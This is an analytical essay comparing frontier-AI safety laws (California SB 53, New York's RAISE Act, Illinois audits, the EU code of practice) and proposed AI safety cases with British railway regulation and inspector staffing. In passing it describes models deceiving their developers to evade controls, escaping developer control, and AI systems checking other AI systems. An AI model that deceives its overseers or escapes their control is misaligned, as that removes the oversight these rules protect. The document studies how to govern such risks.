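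A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. Amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. For the smallest company subject to the full duties, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

This arrangement gives companies a reason to be vague. Suppose Corvane, the invented developer behind the hospital's triage assistant, is large enough to be covered. If it promises to test every new model on a particular set of 400 biology questions and then skips them for one release, it has broken the law. A rival that promised only "appropriate testing" could skip the same questions with much less risk of a penalty.

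Publishing the frameworks discourages vagueness, because customers, journalists and competitors can see which ones are vague. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. By the time it releases a new model, a company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' part in them. By contrast, the public had no right to see a train operator's safety case under the 1994 regulations.

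Stricter proposals did not become law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm. That was much closer to the British duty, since a court could have found a company's precautions inadequate even if it had kept every promise. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its introductory findings. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new trade of AI auditing time to grow. Under the final law, companies only have to describe how they approach using outside assessors.

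### New York, Illinois and the European code

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives its main terms. In the EU, developers can sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. The code's safety chapter is for developers whose models pose systemic risk.

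| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| What they publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | A framework | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to deal with the risk |
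| Official control | No approval; penalties of up to $1 million | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | The AI Office reviews the framework and can demand changes under the Act |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | The company describes its own approach | No yearly audit | Independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions |

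Signatories to the European code set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must justify them to the AI Office. Officials there can therefore tell a company that its criteria are too loose, while no one in California has that job.

Illinois has gone further than the other two states in checking developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. How much these audits achieve will depend on what the auditors examine. The audits in California's abandoned draft would have tested whether a company had followed its own safety protocols. Testing this is much easier than judging whether the protocols were good enough, but it would not catch a company that carefully followed weak ones.

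### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

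The triage assistant would not qualify, however many patients it harmed, because the deaths would be separate incidents in separate hospitals and bad medical advice is not one of the three listed behaviours. SB 53 leaves such products to other laws.

The definition still leaves room for argument because it excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". Suppose a model gathers scattered facts about a nerve agent from forty textbooks and papers, puts them in order and corrects a mistake in one of them. Developers could disagree about whether this is public information or expert-level help.

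Companies have also set different thresholds for catastrophe. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework focuses on "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Buhl and colleagues set the threshold for deaths even higher, in the tens of thousands. The difference may matter little for biological weapons, since a model that could help someone kill 50 people might also help them kill 50,000. It matters more for cyberattacks. An attack that did $3 billion of damage would count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but fall far below OpenAI's threshold, so a company that relied only on the higher figure could overlook a risk that the law covers.

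OpenAI and Google DeepMind also disagreed about manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, saying it would handle the subject through other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, to cover models that could systematically change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations. Each company could defend its reading, because it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to a chatbot's persuasiveness, but a model that could change many people's minds in an emergency might do enormous harm.

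SB 53 leaves this disagreement open because persuasion is not one of its three kinds of conduct. The European code settles it for signatories, including both companies, by listing harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must all assess. Sociologists would call this settlement closure. The code does not specify how much manipulation is too much, so the two companies can still set different thresholds.

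### Incidents that nobody has to report

California requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
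- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Only the last can be a near miss. If thieves copied the weights of a dangerous model but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under this part of the law. A railway with the same rule would record a train passing a red signal only if it then hit something, so it would have no record of the eight trains that passed signal SN109 before the Ladbroke Grove crash. The European code is better in this respect because signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone has been injured.

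A short deadline can also lead to mistaken first reports, because after three days a company may know that something went wrong but not why. SB 53 deals with this by letting developers amend their reports.

Members of the public can report incidents in California too, but they can't read other people's reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary without names. The Attorney General and the Office may also pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, as it does for witnesses who speak to Britain's rail accident investigators. But those investigators publish a detailed account of what happened, so that other companies can check their own trains and track. California's anonymous summary would not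 tell Larkfield, the vendor of the triage assistant, that the model inside its product had been involved in an incident.

Developers must also send the Office summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. They do this every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose. Amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosures.

### Asking developers for a safety case

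A framework describes how a company deals with all its frontier models. Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, propose that developers also write a safety case for each system. Corvane would then have to explain why following its framework kept the risk acceptable, as well as show that it had followed it.

They sketch a safety case for a model that anyone can use through a free account. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model isn't capable of causing such harm, even if someone tries to use it to do so. The evidence is a set of capability tests, reports from outside testers and forecasts of how much the model might improve with better tools. The case allows for a year's progress in such tools. Once they have improved by that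 much, the developer has to write a new case.

Nobody could check a figure of one in ten million from experience, since accident records contain too few accidents to estimate even the much larger risks on the railway. The number in the sketch therefore depends entirely on the argument for it, including the assumption that the testers thought of the right dangers. Buhl and colleagues offer the number as an illustration and expect early safety cases to use broader, qualitative objectives.

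It is also becoming harder for developers to argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. A safety case for such a model has to argue that the safeguards work, that the model itself can be trusted, or that other AI systems have reliably checked it. Buhl and colleagues expected this change and warned in 2024 that there were no well-established methods for supporting these other arguments.

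In other industries, critics say that safety cases give false assurance. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most people who use them think they do.

### Who would accept it?

Buhl and colleagues cite Britain's railway safety case regulations of 2000 as one precedent for requiring a regulator to approve a company's safety case before the company can operate. Those regulations moved the approval decision from Railtrack to the HSE, and the government replaced them in 2006. The precedent therefore supports having an independent regulator make the decision more strongly than it supports the safety case itself.

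Several people could accept or reject an AI safety case, and most have a rough counterpart on the railway:

| Who decides | Nearest railway counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's leadership, after an internal review | None, since operators could not accept their own cases | The company loses money if the answer is no |
| A cloud company that hosts the model | Railtrack before 2001 | It earns money from the model |
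| An outside reviewer whom the developer pays | The independent assessment bodies after 2000 | The developer can choose a lenient one |
| A government regulator | The HSE after 2000 | It may know much less than the developer |

Buhl and colleagues want developers to start with internal review, with different teams writing and examining the case. This is easy to begin and could catch honest mistakes. But Railtrack had a conflict of interest even though it judged documents that another company had written. A developer's board would be deciding whether its own company could sell its newest product.

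One proposal is for regulators to start without any power to block a release. Officials would receive safety cases, learn from them and give advice. They might later gain the power to reject safety cases. A court could also use a safety case afterwards to decide whether a developer had been negligent.

One of their ideas goes beyond the railway regulations: a third party could write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and the regulator would read it alongside the safety case. When a train operator negotiated its safety case with Railtrack, both companies generally wanted the trains to run, and nobody was assigned to argue that they should not. A risk case would work only if its writer could test the model, because otherwise the developer would have nearly all the evidence.

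A reviewer also has to be skilled enough to find the mistakes. Buhl and colleagues treat this as a central lesson from other industries. One of their sources is the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The review found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had started by assuming it was safe, and that the people checking their work had missed the errors.

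Two other railway problems would probably recur. One is a gap between the document and what staff do, as with driver training at Thames Trains. Buhl and colleagues recommend that AI developers keep checking the claims in a safety case after release. If a developer claims in the case that its model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests, it should measure how many the model refuses in actual use. Similarly, the Office of Rail and Road now asks railway companies to base their checks on frontline activity and find weaknesses before anyone is hurt.

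The other problem is who has to write a safety case. The railway regulations left out track contractors and leasing companies. The AI proposal covers companies that design and train frontier systems, but not those that build products on them. Corvane would write a safety case for its model, but neither Larkfield nor the cloud company would have to write one for the triage assistant, where the filter and the software clashed.

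### Starting with principles and moving to rules

SB 53 contains both rules and principles. Its 15-day deadline is a rule, since anyone can tell whether a company has met it. The duty to describe an approach to reducing catastrophic risk is closer to a principle. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that lawmakers should choose how specific to be for each requirement separately, and applies this approach to nine safety practices, from testing models to securing their weights.

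Rules are easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date. Principles suit cases where the regulator doesn't yet know what companies should do. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' abilities. The requirements should probably become more specific over time.

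This advice depends on seven assumptions, and they say that a greater reliance on rules might be better if these turn out to be wrong:

- people understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing fast
- many safety practices are still new
- developers are best placed to improve those practices
- developers' incentives do not match the public interest
- regulators have limited expertise and information
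- regulators are better at judging what a company does than at writing detailed rules
- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires

The last of these assumptions is easy to accept for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The assumptions about regulators are harder to combine, because an official who knows too little to write a good test may also know too little to see that a company's test is bad. The Railway Inspectorate knew about the red signals outside Paddington but trusted Railtrack to deal with them. If the regulator can't form its own view, the company's reading of a principle becomes the law in practice.

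That is why close oversight matters so much to the argument. California has adopted the principles without most of the oversight. The European AI Office has the authority to provide it, and the Illinois audits may supply some from 2028. Schuett, Anderljung and a third author also worked on the safety case proposal, so the two papers do not independently support a flexible approach. They do fit together, because Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases to discover which practices work, then turn those practices into rules for later models of similar ability.

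Rail regulation moved from a principle to a fixed rule when Parliament made the Train Protection and Warning System compulsory. This became easier once engineers had a cheaper device that the law could require. AI lawmakers have no comparable device for most catastrophic risks. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies the law covers. It doesn't require a yearly review of whether any of the ten subjects in a company's safety framework is ready for a fixed rule.

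### Britain's railway regulator and AI

Britain's railway regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, is applying duties from 1974 and 2006 to AI without adding new ones. In January 2026 three government ministers asked it how it would support safe innovation with AI. Its reply, the *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), says the regulator will make sure that railway companies' use of AI stays "transparent, governable, auditable" and consistent with their existing legal duties, but that its role is "not to regulate AI itself".

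Suppose a track owner wants an AI system to look for cracks in photographs of rails. Under ROGS, the 2006 safety regulations, the owner must assess the risks of the change and manage them like any others. If the system misses a crack and a train derails, the owner can't excuse itself by blaming the software. But the regulations don't specify how much testing is enough. If the system finds all of 300 known cracks, the owner can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than 1 per cent of cracks like those. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 cracks with no misses. Two companies could choose different numbers and both believe they had done what was reasonably practicable.

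Guidance could narrow that gap, but the 2025 review of ROGS found that companies had low awareness of existing standards and guidance on digital technology. The Office of Rail and Road plans to publicise them and update its own advice. This is a modest remedy, since people who did not read the old guidance may not read the new.

The duty to co-operate may also be too narrow. RSSB says the duty has worked well at clearly defined interfaces, such as between track and train, but less well at getting companies to share data and knowledge across the industry. Many digital risks involve manufacturers and suppliers outside the railway. The regulator wants manufacturers to co-operate more with the companies that run trains and manage track. A model developer in California has no duty to co-operate under ROGS, so the track owner would have to get what it needed through a contract.

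Software caused problems on the railway before the current interest in AI. In 2017, four trains ran on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales while temporary speed limits were missing from the signalling system. The Office of Rail and Road's *Invitation to Tender (ITT) and Statement of Requirement* (2025) cites this incident as one reason for commissioning help with its first Digital Safety Strategy. The contractor would have about ten weeks and at most £25,000 to review recent incidents and draft both the strategy and a more detailed chapter on the risks.

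The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) promised in *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI in rail and road* (2026) to publish both documents by the end of September 2026. It did not appear to have done so by early December. ORR says its updated guidance on how ROGS applies to AI is due by the end of the year.

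## What regulators need to know: railway inspectors and AI regulators

When the law lets a company decide how to meet a duty, the regulator needs people who can tell a good decision from a bad one. The Railway Inspectorate has been hiring such people since 1840, but it recruited some kinds of expert only years after an accident showed that it needed them. The public bodies that oversee AI developers were set up in 2023 or later and have to recruit from an industry that can pay far more.

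### Army engineers, railway staff and safety inspectors

The first railway inspectors were officers of the Royal Engineers, the British army's engineering corps, and every inspecting officer came from the corps until the late 1960s. ORR's *Making our railways safer* describes the early staff as retired Army officers. They knew about bridges and earthworks and did not depend on the railway companies for a living.

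The inspectors were independent, but they were not always right. In June 1846 the inspector-general, Charles Pasley, approved the bridges and earthworks on a new line from Edinburgh to Berwick. Heavy rain that September put 19 miles of it out of use. Three years later another inspector, Lintorn Simmons, refused to approve the Torksey Viaduct, over the River Trent, because he distrusted its new tubular design. The Institution of Civil Engineers announced that every eminent engineer thought he was wrong. Faced with calls for a parliamentary inquiry, the inspectorate approved the bridge unchanged. The engineers may well have been right, since the bridge had passed every practical test, but the inspectorate had found it very hard to resist a profession that knew more than it did.

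The Board of Trade, which ran the inspectorate, later settled on a more modest role. After the Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879, it explained that an inspector should check a design against precautions that "practice and experience have proved to be necessary", and should not take responsibility for every new idea. This was reasonable for bridges, because engineers had long been building them. The same role would leave an AI regulator with little to check, because developers are still inventing many of their safety practices.

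The last chief inspector from the Royal Engineers retired in 1988. His replacement came from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and the inspectorate moved to the HSE two years later. Since then new inspectors have come either from the HSE or from mid-career jobs on the railway, at first mostly with British Rail. A new inspector might therefore know a lot about signalling and little about enforcing the law, or the other way round.

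The inspectors' work had also changed. *Regulation and Risk* (Hutter, 2001) studied British Rail as a case of "enforced self-regulation", in which the law makes a company control its own risks and inspectors check that it does. An army engineer could judge a viaduct by looking at it and running heavy locomotives across it, but judging whether a company trains its drivers properly takes different skills, and the company usually writes most of the evidence.

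### Too few inspectors and too much trust

Lord Filkin told the House of Lords that the railway inspectorate had 113 inspectors, up from about 49 in 1996 (Hansard, 2002). In 1996 there were a hundred or so railway companies to watch, or roughly two for every inspector. Filkin said the inspectorate had been under-resourced for a privatised railway, because the break-up had multiplied both the companies it had to supervise and the interfaces between them. He was a Labour minister describing a problem that began under the Conservatives, but when a Conservative peer asked whether there had also been too few inspectors from 1997 to 2001, under Labour, he said he could "well believe it".

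According to BBC News, Lord Cullen and the inspectorate's own chief inspector both thought it had lacked resources and vigour before Ladbroke Grove. The World Socialist Web Site (2001), which opposed privatisation, reported that Cullen also criticised the inspectorate's closeness to the railway companies and found that it had accepted their assurances that work was complete when it was not.

An inspector can discover that a company has not done what it promised by going to look or asking for the records, which takes no rare expertise. A larger inspectorate would have had more time to do this, but its inspectors would also have needed managers who expected them to doubt what Railtrack said.

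The inspectorate had an earlier chance to find out what was wrong with the signals outside Paddington. It approved the new layout in 1993, subject to inspection. Around then, according to the World Socialist Web Site, the government changed the rules so that trains could use altered track before inspectors gave final approval, to avoid interrupting services. Nobody carried out a risk assessment, although new schemes had needed one since a collision at Newton, near Glasgow, killed four people in 1991. An inspector who finds a fault after a line opens has to argue for disrupting a working railway, which is much harder than arguing for a delay to a new one. AI regulators have the same reason to want to examine a model before its release.

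Smith called the inspectors "captive". An inspector can be captive by going easy on a company in the hope of a job there, or by coming to see the industry's bad habits as normal after twenty years in it. Cullen's criticisms point to misplaced trust and dependence on the companies' word rather than personal gain. A ban on inspectors taking railway jobs would therefore have done little about SN109, but a rule that an inspector must see finished work before closing a file might have helped.

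### Expertise that arrived late

The inspectorate appointed its first human factors specialist in 2003, 163 years after it was founded. Human factors is the study of how people's senses, habits and tiredness affect their work. A talk by one of the inspectorate's staff, *Moving the UK rail industry beyond compliance to better fatigue management* (Lucas, 2006), lists human factors in the accidents at Southall, Ladbroke Grove and Clapham Junction, where fatigue played a part.

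Fatigue shows what a specialist can add. After Clapham Junction the industry limited safety-critical staff to 12 hours a shift, 72 hours a week and 13 shifts in 14 days, with at least 12 hours between shifts. Lucas points out that these limits reflected what was "operationally achievable" in the 1980s rather than the science of sleep. Someone could stay within them while working six 12-hour night shifts in a week, with 12 hours between shifts to travel home, eat, sleep and travel back. An inspector who had always worked with these limits could check that a company kept to them without asking whether they prevented exhaustion.

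The HSE had experts develop a Fatigue Index, which also accounts for when shifts start, how many come in a row and what breaks people get. The 2006 safety regulations then required companies to have arrangements for managing fatigue. Until then, they had mostly counted hours. But even counting hours would have caught the worst abuses. A track worker who died at Purley Oaks, in south London, in 2001 had worked as many as 46 ten-hour shifts in a row. The HSE prosecuted two companies, and each was fined £20,000.

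The specialist's job also included investigating incidents, training other inspectors and giving expert evidence in court, so one appointment could improve the work of many people. After the Cullen inquiry, the HSE tried to spread another kind of knowledge by developing a toolkit for inspecting a company's safety culture. HSE's *Development and validation of the HMRI safety culture inspection toolkit* explains that the toolkit focuses on a few indicators, such as leadership and two-way communication between managers and staff.

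Software followed a similar course. By March 2024 the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) had a dedicated digital safety inspector, about seven years after temporary speed limits went missing from the signalling system on the Cambrian Coast line. *Working with the rail industry to respond to cyber security threats* (Appleton, 2024) also describes an inspection tool with 63 questions for railway companies, on subjects such as risk assessment, suppliers and staff competence. General inspectors can use the questions, but they still have to recognise a bad answer. On cyber security, at least, ORR acted before an accident. Appleton, its deputy director for railway safety, wrote that cyber security failures had not yet caused an incident on Britain's railways.

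ORR still needed outside help with its first Digital Safety Strategy. The £25,000 it offered would buy 25 days of one consultant's time, at an assumed £1,000 a day. The tender notice, *Digital Safety Strategy and Strategic Risk Chapter Development* (2025), sensibly gave experience twice as much weight as price. But ORR also had to be what Kemp calls an informed customer, and with only one digital specialist, it could lose much of its own knowledge if that person resigned.

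HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models. The institute has plenty of people who understand AI systems but cannot order anyone to do anything, whereas ORR can order a railway company to stop using a dangerous AI system but has few people who understand one.

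### Insiders and outsiders

People from an industry know where its problems are likely to be. A former signaller who visited the control centre at Slough would have known to ask what staff did in the first few seconds after a train passed a red signal. But a former signaller might have thought it normal to wait and see whether the driver stopped. An outsider would be more likely to question that habit, if they found out about it, but could also more easily mistake a stack of Railtrack's studies for progress.

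The Construction Index's *Too close for comfort* reports that the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) has 43 inspectors, with professional backgrounds in either railways or investigation. Mixing the two is a good approach, but it works only if the people who know less about trains feel able to challenge those who know more.

In the 2002 debate Lord Bradshaw raised a different objection to hiring from the industry. He said railway inspectors came from a small pool of engineers, so having more people inspect the work left fewer competent people to do it. The 64 inspectors added since 1996 can't have been a large part of the railway's engineering workforce, but he may have been right about rare specialists, such as signalling designers.

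AI regulators recruit from an even smaller pool. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025) names several people who moved into government from the companies it oversees. Geoffrey Irving went from DeepMind to the AI Security Institute, and Simon Möller went from Google to the EU AI Office's safety unit. Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

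None of this is evidence that regulators hired from AI companies are lenient. A government that refused to hire anyone from an AI company would rule out most of the people who have trained a frontier model. The risk is that these hires bring the companies' assumptions with them, for example about which dangers matter most or how much testing is normal before a release.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether this has happened. On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, although it said it was highly uncertain. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the transcript of a parliamentary committee hearing at which Burnham read out parts of the letter. The letter seems to be only weak evidence that the institute isn't trying to please AI companies,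 because Burnham said that people at the leading companies had also told him governments needed to step in. A better test would be a case where the institute publicly called a model unsafe and its developer disagreed.

Free services can also make a government dependent on the companies that provide them. The October package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab needs good models to do its work and will not regulate either company, but ministers who rely on the two companies for much of its resources may be slower to confront them about other matters.

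### What AI regulators can see and what they can order

The AI Security Institute began with £100 million and had about 250 staff by August 2025, around 90 of them technical. DSIT, its parent department, says the institute has since grown to more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Its first chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it was set up to work like a start-up within government. The institute pays more than most of the civil service, though less than AI companies, and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs.

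But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. The episode is worrying because a request from the companies' home government was enough to interrupt access, even though the companies had not fallen out with the institute. No British law required them to keep sharing their models.

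The AI Security Institute can download open-weight models, so it can study them without anyone's permission. It found that recent open models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the companies shut it out again, it could still learn a lot about what was coming, but not whether the safeguards on a particular closed model worked.

The European Union's AI Office has the legal powers that the British institute lacks. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the office could not enforce them for another year, which it spent helping developers comply, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Since 2 August 2026 developers have had to answer its requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. It can also require them to take measures and penalise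 them if they don't. But developers have until August 2027 to bring most models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The EU's AI Office has fewer people to use these powers than its supporters wanted. In mid-2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two units that matter most, on compliance and on the risks of the most advanced models, at 71 people, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. If the office fills all of those posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200 in those units. A report described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160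 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Transformer found several reasons why the office struggled to hire in 2025. The office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, which are lightly taxed, while technical staff at the top AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year. It can employ only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring took months, so some candidates accepted other jobs. At least two of its staff left for the British institute that year. The office's budget was €46.5 million, less than half of what the institute had started with.

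| | Railway Inspectorate in 2002 | UK AI Security Institute in 2026 | EU AI Office in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 113 inspectors | More than 100 technical staff | 71 in the two main supervisory units |
| Access | Legal right to enter and inspect | Companies' agreement | Legal right to information and, where necessary, models |
| Can it order changes? | Yes | No | Yes |

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of a federal standards agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It started small, with up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, and tested models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But American companies have strong reasons to co-operate with CAISI because the US government can cut off their customers, as it did to Anthropic in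 June 2026, while Britain has much less influence over them.

The American states mostly rely on what developers tell them. California's Attorney General can take a developer to court for breaking its own safety framework, but only if someone notices the breach. The state's disaster agency receives the incident reports, so it now needs staff who can judge a claim that a model deceived its developer. New York's RAISE Act sets up an AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which at least has long experience supervising companies with complicated products. These bodies don't need to match a developer's best researchers, because much of their job is to check whether a company ran the tests it promised. A good investigator with access to the test records could do that.

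### Who pays the auditor?

Governments can also leave some of the checking to private auditors, as Illinois will from 2028. An audit firm can pay staff more than a government and work for several developers. But if each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

Suppose an audit firm earns £8 million a year, £2 million of it from Corvane, the invented model developer. If the firm reports that Corvane skipped half its safety tests, Corvane may hire someone else next year, and the firm would lose a quarter of its income. If it writes a gentler report, it will probably suffer only if something goes badly wrong and somebody reads the old audit. Honest auditors may resist this pressure, but they may lose clients to less honest ones. Railtrack's independent assessors had a similar problem after 2000, because Railtrack chose them.

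Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the AI Security Institute could help set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and that Britain's national accreditation body could then certify the firms that met them. Certification would help buyers avoid incompetent auditors but would do less about lenient ones, because a firm with excellent staff can still want to keep its largest client. Certification would work better if the regulator chose the auditor from the certified list and billed the developer.

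Ministers also want to encourage auditing as a business. Britain's AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, according to an official estimate. Ministers may therefore hesitate to strike off firms for being too soft on their clients. The Department of Energy once had a similar conflict over offshore oil.

An auditor may also be unable to publish what it finds. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham about AI, told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe. A company can have good reasons to redact, such as keeping attackers from learning how its defences work. But readers can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company, so someone else, ideally a regulator, needs to see the full text.

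Burnham proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps by working inside their laboratories. An embedded expert could see test results as they came in and hear what worried the staff. But people who work together tend to trust each other, and one of Cullen's criticisms of the railway inspectors was that they were too trusting. Moving the experts to a different company every year or two would help, but they would leave just as they had learned how each company worked.

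### What could be copied from the railway

Railway companies pay for ORR's safety work through a levy based largely on their turnover. A levy on AI developers could raise a lot of money at a low rate. If five developers each had €20 billion in yearly revenue, a levy of 0.05 per cent would raise €50 million, slightly more than the AI Office's budget in 2025. The law would have to fix the rate so that a company could not bargain over it whenever it disliked what the regulator did. Britain would first need a law that covered these companies, and most of the largest are American. More money also wouldn't remove the EU's rigid pay scales or its citizenship rule.

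Secondment, in which one organisation temporarily lends a member of staff to another, is a cheap way to share expertise. It suits the railway fairly well, because a track engineer lent to a regulator for a year is unlikely to learn anything that would seriously harm a competitor. But an engineer lent by OpenAI might see Anthropic's unreleased models, and would probably own shares worth much more than a government salary. Secondments between public bodies avoid most of these problems. Three months of an AI Security Institute engineer's time could be worth more to ORR than a £25,000 contract, though the engineer would know more about language models than about cracked rails. The institute would also have to agree to spare the engineer, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn it against overstretching its technical staff.

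A shared standards body, like the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), is harder to copy. The AI industry has something similar in the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work together on safety. But train operators' licences require them to follow RSSB's standards, and an AI developer needs no licence to release a model. Part of the Treasury's extra money is for the AI Security Institute to develop technical standards, but developers could ignore them unless a law or a large customer required them.

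Appleton says ORR has already been working with RSSB on standards for software that trains and signals depend on. RSSB's members can insist that their suppliers follow these standards, but a train operator that buys an AI product built on someone else's model has little power over the company that trained the model, because it is a tiny customer.
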